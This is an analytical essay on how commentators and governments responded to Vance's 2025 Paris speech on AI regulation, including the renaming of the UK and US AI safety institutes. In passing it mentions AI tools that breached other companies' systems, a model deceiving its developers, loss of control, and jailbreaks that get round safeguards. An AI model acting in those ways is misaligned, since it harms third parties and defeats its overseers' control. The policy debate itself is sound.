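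These aims can conflict. A nationalist may want the government to direct AI companies, while a techno-optimist usually wants it to leave them alone. Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative think tank, raised this problem in *An America First agenda for AI?*, a column in the Christian magazine WORLD. He liked Vance's promise to put workers first, but pointed out that keeping it would require regulation to close off uses of AI that simply destroy jobs, and presumably public investment. He wondered whether an administration with technology executives "lining up outside the Oval Office" was ready to put the nation's interests above the market's. Robert Wright predicted in his newsletter, NonZero, that once AI began to disrupt people's lives, Vance would struggle to please both the movement's traditionalists and his friends in Silicon Valley.

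### Regulation costs growth

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called Biden's approach to AI "fundamentally fear-based". He prefers "permissionless innovation", in which people can try out a new technology without first getting official approval. He rejects the precautionary principle, which requires developers to show that something is safe. There is a serious case for his preference, because the harm caution does is hard to see, as when a medicine is never developed.

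His evidence of fear comes mostly from the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", a Biden White House document that described algorithms as "unsafe, ineffective, or biased". The worries there are about discrimination and access to services. Biden addressed bioweapons and loss of control in his executive order, which required companies to report to the government but not to get its permission.

The growth argument works only if Biden's rules, or the rules likely to follow them, slow American companies enough to outweigh any harm they prevent. Biden's order itself does not seem to have slowed the companies' development of their models. It was in force for almost fifteen months, and at the end Vance still regarded the United States as the world leader. Will Rinehart (2025), in *AI's Emerging Paradox*, a piece for the American Enterprise Institute, noted that agencies had issued more than 500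 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, which Trump's revocation of the order did not by itself cancel. If he was right, the revocation did not free the industry from much.

In *The DeepSeek AI Freakout* (2025), The Wall Street Journal's editorial board thought that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek was vindicating Trump's decision. The board credited entrepreneurs rather than state planners, since a hedge fund trader had founded DeepSeek as a start-up. It doubted that bureaucrats could oversee thousands of AI models, and feared that more regulation would make it harder to compete with China.

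Biden's interim threshold, though, covered only models trained with enormous amounts of computing power, so he had not asked anyone to oversee thousands of models. A model trained with as little computing power as DeepSeek's would have fallen far below the threshold, and an American start-up that followed DeepSeek's example would have had nothing to report.

The board also argued that open-source models, which anyone can download, let the public do the testing. Public testing works well enough for the fault the board mentioned, DeepSeek's refusal to answer questions sensitive in Beijing, but it works badly for a model that can help someone make a pathogen, because anyone who wanted that help would already have a copy by the time the public found out.

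Rinehart drew a more worrying lesson from DeepSeek. He wrote that if good models are cheap to train, then Russia, Iran, Pakistan or even a single billionaire might build one. A threshold based on computing power would miss some of those models, which suggests that Biden's rule was badly designed but gives the government little reason to stop monitoring powerful models.

Supporters of the growth argument can reply that a light requirement may become a heavy one, and that companies plan for the rules they expect. The Washington Post's editorial board reasoned this way in May 2026, when Trump postponed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of powerful models before their release. The board called the decision "prudent", according to NonZero. It accepted that the order was limited to cybersecurity, but thought officials could easily have extended it to "more nebulous 'safety' concerns".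 That was possible, but the same could be said of almost any rule, so the board needed some evidence that this one was especially likely to grow.

Thierer also had an objection that did not depend on growth. In January, also for the R Street Institute, he argued that Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a law meant to encourage production, to regulate software without asking Congress. If lawmakers thought the country needed an AI Safety Institute, he wanted them to authorize one and define its powers. Someone who is very worried about AI could agree, since a president cannot abolish by decree what Congress has put into law. Rinehart suspected that Trump might want to keep Biden's expanded powers over the industry.

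Some free-market writers nevertheless doubted that Trump would deliver growth. In *Will Trump Embrace the AI Future or Succumb to His Protectionist Impulses?*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, Jack Nicastro (2025) warned that trade restrictions would make chips more expensive and that antitrust cases could stifle AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump’s AI Action Plan* also suggested that the July plan might be industrial policy in practice.

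### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

Vance had suspected regulatory capture for some time before he went to Paris. According to GZERO Media's *Vance offers AI contradictions*, he had claimed that technology companies talked about existential risk to lobby for friendlier regulations.

Testing, paperwork and lawyers can cost a company with fifty employees almost as much as one with fifty thousand, so a rule that treats them alike is a heavier burden on the smaller one. There is some evidence that companies have asked for such rules. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested to a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models.

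The newsletter From the New World went much further and described an "SBF strategy", named after Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was later convicted of fraud. It claims that Bankman-Fried lobbied Congress for aggressive regulation that would fall on his competitors, and that the AI safety movement did the same. He had funded safety groups and invested heavily in Anthropic, and after FTX collapsed, another billionaire, Dustin Moskovitz, funded the same groups. The newsletter treats these connections as signs of "collusion" and "corruption" but offers no evidence of an agreement to use safety rules against competitors. Donors who sincerely believed that AI could kill everyone would fund the same groups, and might well invest in the company they most trusted to be careful.

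Even if the motives were that bad, the rules could still be good. A large airline gains when a small one can't afford to meet safety standards, but passengers also benefit from those standards because fewer planes crash. A lobbyist's interest in a rule is a good reason to distrust the lobbyist's evidence and look for evidence from someone else.

In *Emergency blog post*, written after the speech, Miles Brundage agreed that governments should be wary of capture by industry, and said he had left OpenAI partly so that people would take his views on policy more seriously. But he pointed out that large companies were not the only ones warning of serious risks, and he thought the International AI Safety Report seemed well protected from industry influence. He added that company leaders kept warning of catastrophe under Trump even though they had little incentive to do so. This last point is weaker,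 because calling a product dangerously powerful can also help to sell it.

Companies have an interest in deregulation too. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who had criticized Biden's approach, sat on Meta's board. Michael Richards (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed the speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift" and warned against letting American states copy European rules. To be consistent, a writer who rejects a rule because some companies want it should also reject a repeal because other companies want it.

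Regulatory capture is easier to judge one rule at a time. If a rule reflects capture, it should burden small companies more than large ones, and large companies should support it. Biden's reporting duty fits poorly because its computing threshold aimed it at the companies able to spend the most. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, also fits poorly, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's support for regulation has been lukewarm at best. A licensing scheme that existing companies helped design and newcomers had to pass would fit much better, and Vance's warning would be worth heeding if Congress ever proposed one.

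In *The Paris AI Summit*, a post for Oxford's AI ethics blog, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green responded to Vance's concern for competition by arguing that anyone who takes market fairness seriously should also ask whether to tolerate an AI economy dominated by a few powerful companies. Vance had once tweeted that it was "time to break Google up", and he admired Lina Khan, who had pursued the technology giants as head of the Federal Trade Commission under Biden. But Khan was stepping down and her successor had signalled a retreat. Tasioulas and his co-authors thought people were entitled to doubt Vance's sincerity unless the administration enforced competition law more vigorously.

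Several of Vance's admirers wanted the government to defend the largest technology companies. *What Vance Left Unsaid in Paris* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued that the United States leads in AI because its biggest companies are big enough to plan more than $300 billion of investment in a single year. ITIF wanted Trump to defend them against the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest online platforms, and to end what it saw as predatory attacks on them at home. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board also told Republicans to rethink their "antitrust obsessions". The capture argument is of little use to people who hold this view, since they are themselves asking the government to protect large companies.

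### Safety as a cover for censorship

In a passage that RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025) reproduced for conservative readers, Vance said that stopping a predator from preying on a child online is very different from stopping adults from reading an opinion that the government thinks is misinformation. Many of his admirers cared about this part of the speech most. Hodges took him to mean that excessive caution "fuels ideological censorship". Díaz joked that European leaders consider anything missing from "the woke catechism" to be hate speech. In the National Review article *AI (and Other) Wars*, Andrew Stuttaford (2025) described EU rulemaking as a way for Brussels to assert control over areas that once belonged to national parliaments.

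This view rests on the premise that people who say they are making AI safe are really deciding which opinions it may express. This is partly true, because technology companies had long used "safety" to cover offensive content as well as weapons. Vance's example was an image generator that showed George Washington as black. But no law required such pictures, so repealing a regulation would not have prevented them. Google, whose Gemini model produced the best-known ones, chose its own settings and paused the feature after people complained.

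If everything that concerns opinions were removed, little would remain of a law against misinformation, but most of the catastrophic-risk section of Biden's order would survive, including the tests for help with biological weapons. To discredit those provisions, a critic would have to show that officials used them to suppress lawful opinions, and none of these writers did. From the New World came closest, alleging that Biden had used British and European regulators to impose on Americans what he could not impose at home, but it named no opinion that anyone had suppressed.

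Vance's promise of AI without ideological bias creates a similar problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as bias. In *The Veep Speaks AI, but to whom?*, Aaron Mannes called perfectly neutral AI a shibboleth and wondered whether Vance really wanted it. Tasioulas and colleagues were more concerned about other countries. They argued that nations with different histories reasonably set different limits on speech, and that a government that puts America first should accept that others will put themselves first. They suspected that a uniform American standard would serve technology companies' commercial interests more than free expression.

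### Europe as a warning

Matthew Lynn wrote *Vance is right, Europe is smothering AI* for the British magazine The Spectator on the day of the speech. He said the EU had "killed its AI industry stone dead" and blamed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which he thought had imposed strict rules too quickly and driven most entrepreneurs elsewhere. He claimed the law's only real effect was that giants such as Apple were switching off AI functions in Europe.

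Martin Ehl was more hopeful in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny. According to The Week's summary of his column, he argued that DeepSeek had shown the race was still wide open, so Trump was right to remove restraints on AI, and Europe would "miss the boat" if it kept focusing on regulation. Thierer also wanted Europe to race alongside the United States, because he feared that autocratic governments would fill the gap if regulation crippled Western companies. Lynn thought it was probably too late for Europe to catch up. If so, Europe has less to gain from following Vance's advice than Lynn's headline suggests.

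Hardly anyone disputes that Europe is behind, but these writers' argument also depends on regulation being the cause. The Pelican Institute, a Louisiana think tank, blamed regulation and cited a 2024 report by the European Court of Auditors, which said the EU "failed to accelerate AI investment on a par with global leaders". The quoted sentence describes a shortage of investment and doesn't attribute it to regulation.

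The timing weakens Lynn's argument. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its first prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025, nine days before Vance spoke. Businesses react to laws before they apply, so the Act may already have done some damage, but the American companies had built their lead well before then. Apple had blamed the delay to its AI features on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The GDPR, which Vance had also attacked, is a more plausible cause because it had applied since 2018. Díaz complained about the pop-ups it produces.

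China is a harder case for the argument that regulation holds back AI. Its government makes companies vet public chatbots for political content, which is a heavy rule, yet DeepSeek still alarmed investors on Wall Street. Money, engineers and electricity may matter more than regulation. The best test would be whether the EU caught up after relaxing its laws, and its leaders seemed willing to relax them. DW noted that von der Leyen used the words "rules" and "regulations" only once in her speech to the summit.

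The laws these writers blamed for Europe's lag deal mostly with competition, privacy, online content and everyday uses of AI. Even if those laws did cause the lag, that would have little bearing on whether Washington should test if frontier models could help someone make bioweapons.

### How dangerous did they think AI was?

Most of the approving writers did not discuss whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The subject is absent from the Free Press item, Lynn's and Díaz's columns, and The Week's summary of Ehl. A short piece can't cover everything, and the Free Press did point readers to Paul Kingsnorth's essay "Rage Against the Machine" alongside one by Andreessen on how AI will save the world. But it is difficult to show that safety rules do more harm than good without considering the harm they might prevent.

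The newsletter From the New World came closest to denying that AI could cause human extinction, treating such talk as a "Doomsayer" story that interested parties had promoted. It gave no technical reason to think extinction was impossible.

Others wrote as though the risks were real but manageable. Hodges repeated Vance's assurance that not all safety concerns would be dropped, and objected only to overemphasizing them. Steidler expected the United States to be "far more focused" on opportunity than on safety risks. Thierer disliked the gloom of the earlier summits and the groups that wanted to pause AI development, but he could imagine Congress authorizing a safety institute and Trump keeping some of Biden's policies. The Journal's board trusted the public to test open models. None of them explained how to manage a system that had escaped its developers' control.

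Brundage thought Vance himself might belong in this group. He suggested that Vance would accept very light regulation if it dealt only with the most extreme risks and large companies had not captured it. Brundage inferred this by elimination from the other risks that Vance played down, and conceded that Vance had never quite said he was open to any new rule.

Littlejohn was the one who said plainly that AI was dangerous. He did not think it was "safetyism" to point out the dangers of what may be the most powerful technology in history, and he worried especially about children, deepfake pornography and homework done by chatbot. He also compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1940s and 1950s, when the United States was ahead and an authoritarian rival was close behind. He reasoned that in such a race it is better to have a dangerous product in American hands than to let an enemy dominate the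 industry, so too much hand-wringing could itself be disastrous. But he noted that the comparison was imperfect, because the US government tightly controlled even private nuclear power, whereas companies were putting AI to use throughout the economy in a breakneck competition for profit.

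## The view that extinction talk should go and testing should stay

The alarmed writers thought governments had abandoned safety, and Vance's admirers were mostly glad of it. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thought governments had abandoned only the part they should have. Two weeks after the summit, MacCarthy (2025) argued in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* that they now had a chance to marginalize the fear of human extinction for good while continuing to test AI models for dangers he considered real. He took his title from Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. Tegmark had complained that Paris "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley.

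### MacCarthy's argument

MacCarthy starts in March 2023, when Tegmark's institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest experiments. Its signatories worried about building minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete, and replace us". In May, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. MacCarthy thinks politicians were embarrassed to endorse what sounded like science fiction but afraid to dismiss it, so they adopted the phrase "AI safety". The phrase was broad enough to cover national security, hacking and disinformation, and it also placated the people who feared extinction.

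MacCarthy objects that the phrase had always suggested machines escaping human control. He points to the Bletchley Declaration, which mentioned "issues of control" and catastrophic harm, and says the Seoul summit continued this focus "to the exclusion of almost all other AI concerns". That is unfair to Seoul, where ministers also worried about chemical and biological weapons, which MacCarthy himself counts among the real dangers.

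Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in late 2023, and the leading companies voluntarily let them test new models. In late 2024 they published joint pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MacCarthy said the institutes concentrated on risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, but that their name made many people take them for "hot-beds of concern about existential risk". He thought a different name would let the public see what they actually did. He wanted the testing to continue "under whatever name", but wondered whether the American institute would survive Trump's review of Biden's policies.

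This history counts against his claim that existential risk was a distraction. If the institutes did good work on urgent dangers when talk of extinction was most fashionable, the talk doesn't seem to have distracted them. His point about reputation is stronger, since a new government can easily close an office that seems to be concerned with science fiction. He calls loss of control speculative but gives no other reason to think it far-fetched. His advice about the name doesn't depend on that, though, because someone who expects AI to escape control could also accept a duller name if it kept the testers in their jobs.

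MacCarthy did not fully support the American position either. He regretted that the United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris declaration, because signing would have confirmed that governments had moved on from speculative risks. He called the refusal "a missed opportunity", the phrase Dario Amodei had used to complain that the summit did too little about those risks.

### Three writers who partly agreed

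Tasioulas and his fellow Oxford ethicists had welcomed the change of rhetoric eleven days before MacCarthy did. They were glad that the Paris declaration had moved away from existential threats and towards sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and especially the future of work. They wanted governments to stop treating safety as the overarching heading for AI regulation, but they also wanted much more regulation. Vance had promised that AI would help workers. They replied, drawing on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, that this would take antitrust enforcement, incentives for tools that make workers more productive, and unions with some influence over how employers use AI. They also wanted democratic allies to agree on a shared approach to regulation. They agreed with MacCarthy about the language, but their post doesn't mention the institutes' tests, which he wanted to save.

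Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, objected to the term "AI safety". In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (Ng, 2025), a letter to his readers during the week of the summit, he said he was "thrilled" by the American focus on opportunity. He compared AI to a laptop, whose safety depends on how someone uses it, so he preferred the term "responsible AI", which puts the duty on the people who build and use particular applications. He still wanted to stamp out harmful applications, such as deepfake pornography, misinformation, unsafe medical diagnoses and addictive products.

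Ng admits that some things are unsafe however carefully people use them. A badly built aeroplane may crash even with a skilled pilot. So his argument depends on AI being more like a laptop than an aeroplane, which he asserts without giving much of a reason. If he is right, a government should inspect a medical chatbot but has little reason to test the general model behind it. MacCarthy took the opposite view, at least about weapons, disinformation and hacking, which he said developers must manage "at the model level". On his view, inspecting the chatbot is not enough, because anyone can put the same model to another use. Both men would have welcomed the same speech, but they would have disagreed about whether to keep the testing institutes.

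Ng also blamed Bletchley for slowing European AI by wasting time on "science-fiction" fears. He gave no evidence for this, and the declaration signed there required nothing of any company.

Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher, differed from the others in thinking that severe risks are real and coming soon. He was pleased that Vance had promised to protect both AI technologies and chips from theft. Since Vance mentioned the two separately, Brundage took him to mean that companies should guard model weights, code and technical secrets as well as hardware. He called security "in some respects" the new safety. He argued that people had neglected it for too long, and that the work had to start early because secure chips and data centres take years to build. He thought it should also appeal to both parties, since it isn't ideological and only China and Russia want American AI to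 be easy for them to steal.

Brundage noticed that the word safety had acquired a bad reputation in some circles, and he thought security "may have more staying power", though he wasn't celebrating the end of safety. He was writing mainly about protecting models from thieves, while MacCarthy cared about finding out what the models could help people do. A government could easily do one and neglect the other. Even a company that guards its model perfectly might sell access to a customer who wants help making a pathogen.

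### The new names

On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance spoke, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name would reflect the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

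Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) added that other programmes in his department dealt with bias. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, written for the national security site Lawfare, Jakub Kraus (2025) allowed that the renaming might be seen as "largely a surface-level brand makeover", but pointed out that in 2023 the institute had pledged to study bias and misinformation. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* also called the renaming a significant departure from the original mandate. Kyle's assurance is believable for the weapons tests but hard to reconcile with the 2023 pledge.

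MacCarthy praised the British renaming, though he thought it would be "unfortunate" if the institute downgraded bias along with existential risk. He seems to have overlooked that Kyle's list of priorities left out disinformation, which MacCarthy had listed as one of the real risks the institutes existed to study.

On 3 June, the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (US Department of Commerce, 2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name that contains neither "safety" nor "security". Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but soon afterwards promised to keep AI systems secure to "our national security standards". Paulo Carvao (2025), writing from Harvard's Kennedy School, found the language "somewhat contradictory" and thought the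 emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation".

Lutnick's list of CAISI's duties was clearer. The staff would make voluntary agreements with companies and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". They would compare American systems with those of adversaries and look for backdoors in the latter. Oddly for a testing laboratory, they would also represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of its technology.

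Readers of this list drew opposite conclusions. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement published by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A month later, Carvao (2025) wrote that "language is never neutral" and that the government had turned away from reducing long-term risks and toward speed and competitiveness. Carson could point to the weapons tests that remained, and Carvao to the new campaign against foreign rules.

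Lutnick's talk of censorship also suggests that MacCarthy had found only one reason "safety" had become a liability. MacCarthy thought the word put people off because it made them think of extinction. According to Kraus, some Republicans suspected it was a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, had accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with Biden-era censorship. An institute could have renounced all interest in extinction without satisfying Cruz, who was more likely to be satisfied by a promise to leave bias and free speech alone.

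Alexandra Reeve Givens, who had sat on the Paris summit's steering committee, suspected that the British had something like this in mind. In a *Lawfare Daily* podcast about whether governments were moving from safety to security (Frazier, Givens and colleagues, 2025), she said the British renaming felt like "political pandering".

### What "security" leaves out

The main objection to MacCarthy is that renaming an institute can change its work. Ministers use the name to explain what they are paying for, and managers may use it to decide which projects belong there. The word "security", like talk of national strength, applies most easily where there is an enemy, such as a criminal, a spy or a hacker.

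The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act*, drafted in June 2026, shows how this works in practice. It would rename CAISI again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The center's director would have to improve defences against seven threats, including tampering with a model, copying it by extraction, and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get round its safeguards. Nearly all seven need an attacker, though data leakage can happen by accident. The director would also arrange voluntary tests of whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

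Loss of control can happen without an attacker, and Lutnick's word "demonstrable" makes it even harder to include, since nobody could safely demonstrate the worst case. His list does cover "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems. An American model that deceived its American developers would have to fall under a more general heading. The 2026 bill leaves a little more room for this risk by including research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

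The British definition was broader than the institute's new name suggested. On the day MacCarthy's article appeared, Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. He cited the International AI Safety Report, said the country could not afford to ignore such risks, and called the renamed institute "critical to this mission". MacCarthy praised Kyle's decision for leaving speculative fears behind, but Kyle had put one of those fears back in the institute's remit.

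Treating AI testing as a matter of national security leaves out bias. A hiring program that rejects good applicants because of their race harms them, but it involves no enemy and doesn't threaten the state. Kyle said other officials would handle bias. MacCarthy thought any institute that tests AI should assess it, because developers have to correct it in the model and shouldn't leave it to the businesses that use their products. Givens argued more broadly that banks, hospitals and software companies want to know whether AI tools are reliable, as do the people whose lives the tools affect. She thought a government that attended only to national security would fail both groups.

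The new name for the institutes also leaves out AI's effects on work, although "safety" never covered them very well either. Testing a model before release can show whether it writes good legal briefs, but not how many junior lawyers a firm will dismiss. Brundage, who had helped build a team that worked on AI and jobs, wrote that there was "no plan" to ensure that AI would assist workers without replacing them.

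Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, doubted that the new name would even produce good security. In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, Khlaaf (2025) warned that officials might apply "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" and clear AI for military use before it was ready. She argued that the models can themselves be a weakness because adversaries can extract sensitive data used to train them. She wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. The British government had announced the new name alongside an agreement to work with Anthropic on public services and economic growth.

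### What the institutes did next

The British institute's later record mostly supports MacCarthy. Losing the word "safety" evidently did not stop it from testing the best American models. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026 by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the institute with CAISI. It points out that the technical documents for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that the British testers found and none that CAISI found. The British institute also worked closely with the country's cybersecurity centre, and its chief technology officer advised the prime minister on AI.

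CAISI also continued testing. According to its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and agreed to help evaluate AI that federal agencies buy. Several companies agreed in 2026 to give CAISI early access to their models. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, still held the title of head of AI safety at CAISI, according to Transformer.

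But the centre had little power and was losing influence. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer found that the centre's evaluations had little effect on the government's decisions about releasing the newest models, and no law required anyone to act on them.

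The ban on publishing shows that treating AI testing as a security matter gives officials a ready reason to keep the results secret, a drawback that neither MacCarthy nor Brundage had discussed. On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered officials including the director of the National Security Agency to set up a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of advanced models. The agency's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House to ask that CAISI be allowed to publish again. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), released by his office, he praised CAISI's public reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models for helping American businesses avoid them. Brundage had been right that Republicans would support work on security.

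The secrecy continued through the autumn. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials had declined to give key documents about the voluntary tests to a nonprofit, despite an agreement reached after a lawsuit. An Associated Press article, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), contrasted AI with cars. Government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the results so buyers can compare them.

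The tests had narrowed too. In August 2026, Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the administration's new voluntary tests would measure how well the most advanced models can hack. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Measuring hacking skill is useful after such an incident, but testers can't learn from it whether a model will break into a system that nobody meant it to attack. They have to study how models behave when their instructions are unclear or their safeguards fail, which is closer to what people at Bletchley had meant by control.

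On 29 September Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI was then renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The opening description of its mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is the same as before, except that "SI" has replaced "AI". This is good evidence that officials can rename an institute without changing its duties. The new name also echoes "superintelligence", a favourite word of the people whose fears MacCarthy wanted to marginalize.

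By November CAISSI had no permanent head, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials there. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings that the industry disliked, while others hoped that being closer to Trump would bring the centre more attention and money. The Associated Press put the centre's annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer put the British budget at nearly six times the American one, probably because it also counted a government loan that raised the American total to about $15 million.

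These differences in money and political standing explain what happened to the two institutes better than their names do. Both dropped "safety" within four months of each other, but only the American one had to work for a White House that distrusted Anthropic and kept intervening in its affairs. The draft bill would make the centre more secure by writing it into law and authorizing $20 million a year, but its director would have no power to enforce anything and no duty to publish evaluations, and the law would expire after five years.

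## The view that risk is best argued as a matter of national strength

MacCarthy wanted to keep the government's tests and stop talking about extinction. Other writers still described the stakes as enormous, but their greatest fear was that the wrong country would own the technology. Two British columnists had taken this position by 26 January 2025, six days after Trump revoked Biden's order, and they reached opposite verdicts on the revocation.

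### Two columns on one Sunday

Sean Thomas, in The Spectator's *Has Donald Trump saved the world?* (2025), spotted the revocation of Biden's order in the White House's long list of cancelled orders and called it a policy switch that "might save us all". He admitted that the order looked benign. Vance's admirers would soon share some of his complaints about it, such as Senator Ted Cruz's charge that it imposed "woke" testing standards. But Thomas was more concerned that the United States and China were racing to build AGI and then superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, and that whoever got there first would "possibly, probably, rule the world". The catastrophe he feared was Xi Jinping holding that power.

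Will Hutton's Observer column, published online by The Guardian as *AI is a force for good* (2025), ranked the revocation "among the most serious" of the fears about Trump, alongside the threats to the US constitution and to Greenland. Hutton recalled Stephen Hawking's warning about AI, the 2023 call for a pause and the upcoming Paris summit. He called such efforts "noble stuff" but told readers to "consign to history" all of them. So he had judged the safety argument politically finished more than two weeks before Vance spoke. He argued that Britain should make its own AI and stop depending on American companies. He backed a government plan for a UK Sovereign AI unit, and an industrial policy like that of Japan or Singapore in the 1960s.

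Both men thought AI would transform the world within a few years, and both linked the revocation to Stargate, the $500 billion data centre project announced the same week. They also assumed that the country with the best systems would set the terms for everyone else. Someone who accepts that assumption will soon care more about who owns a system than about whether it is safe.

Thomas and Hutton also both exaggerated what Trump had cancelled. Thomas saw "a real risk" that Biden's order would throw away the American lead, although it mainly required a few companies to report to the government. He worried that companies would move to the Gulf for land and energy, but revoking a reporting rule would not provide more of either. Hutton wrote as though common testing standards had been protecting the public from biological and nuclear dangers, when the government had barely begun to write those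 standards.

Their main disagreement was about whom to fear. Thomas trusted the United States with superintelligence, or at least trusted it much more than China. Hutton feared an American "hegemony" and did not want to depend on China either. He also thought AI could do terrible damage whoever owned it, such as through an error in gene editing or a failure in AI-controlled nuclear weapons. Thomas never considered that the winner might be unable to control what it had built. He took the phrase "God-like" from a warning he attributed to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. Sullivan is an odd authority to cite for cancelling the government's rules, because in the words Thomas quoted, he wanted the government to join forces with AI companies and shape global rules.

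Hutton's proposal does not address his fears very well. A British AI company could not stop an American one from releasing a dangerous model, and it would add another competitor to the commercial race that he blamed for recklessness. The proposal makes more sense as a way to gain bargaining power, since a country with no AI industry has little to offer or withhold. A year later, *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) gave middle powers almost the opposite advice. Leicht and Ball thought these countries could compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. On that view, Britain should aim to be a very good customer, a role that Hutton found humiliating.

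### Three ways to restate the risk

Writers who put AI risk in national terms made at least three different arguments. Thomas saw winning as the way to stay safe. Grant made the American version of that argument in *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China*, written for the Lexington Institute, a defence think tank, and praised Trump for "cleaning house". A second group argued that unsafe AI weakens the country that builds it. A third thought that no country could protect its own people without some cooperation from its main rival.

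These arguments lead to different policies. If a country protects itself by winning, its government should remove whatever slows its companies down. If unsafe AI weakens the country that builds it, the government should test models at home, whatever China does. If cooperation is needed, the government should talk to Beijing and perhaps make a deal. Because all three arguments sound patriotic, a politician can praise one while believing another.

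### Klein and Buchanan

The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, formerly Biden's special adviser on AI, in the 4 March episode of The Ezra Klein Show, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025). Both expected something close to AGI during Trump's term. Klein observed that Americans argued about nearly everything to do with AI except the aim of getting to AGI before China, and he asked why that mattered so much.

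Buchanan thought the first country to get there would gain great economic, military and intelligence advantages. In hacking, for example, he did not want China to have a much stronger system than the United States. He also quoted President Kennedy's argument that America had to be pre-eminent in space to help decide whether space became a place of peace or war. So a senior adviser in the administration that had put safety first also believed that winning gave some protection.

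Buchanan differed from Thomas about the purpose of a lead. He defended export controls on advanced chips because they slowed China down and gave the United States time. He wanted to "spend that lead on safety" and on coordination, possibly with the Chinese. Klein replied that Buchanan was no longer in power. A lead that one government builds in order to be careful passes to its successor, which may use it to go faster.

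Klein compared building AI to summoning an ally that nobody understands, and thought it dangerous to do so during a struggle between two superpowers. He asked whether cutting off China's supply of chips had made it a fiercer competitor. Buchanan had studied the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look like threats to another. He said that refusing to sell your best technology was not a declaration of war, and that he had flown to Geneva to discuss AI safety with Chinese officials. Klein doubted that the Chinese had misunderstood US intentions. If he was right, talks could have only a limited effect, because China had correctly seen that the US was trying to hold it back.

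Buchanan agreed with much of Vance's speech in Paris but denied that safety and opportunity were fundamentally in tension. He said crashes put people off travelling by train in the early days of American railways. Air brakes, standard track widths and signals that kept trains apart then made the railways safer, which allowed them to grow. Klein answered with the example of nuclear power, where accidents that mostly killed few people frightened the public. Governments then regulated the industry so heavily that its supporters think they strangled it.

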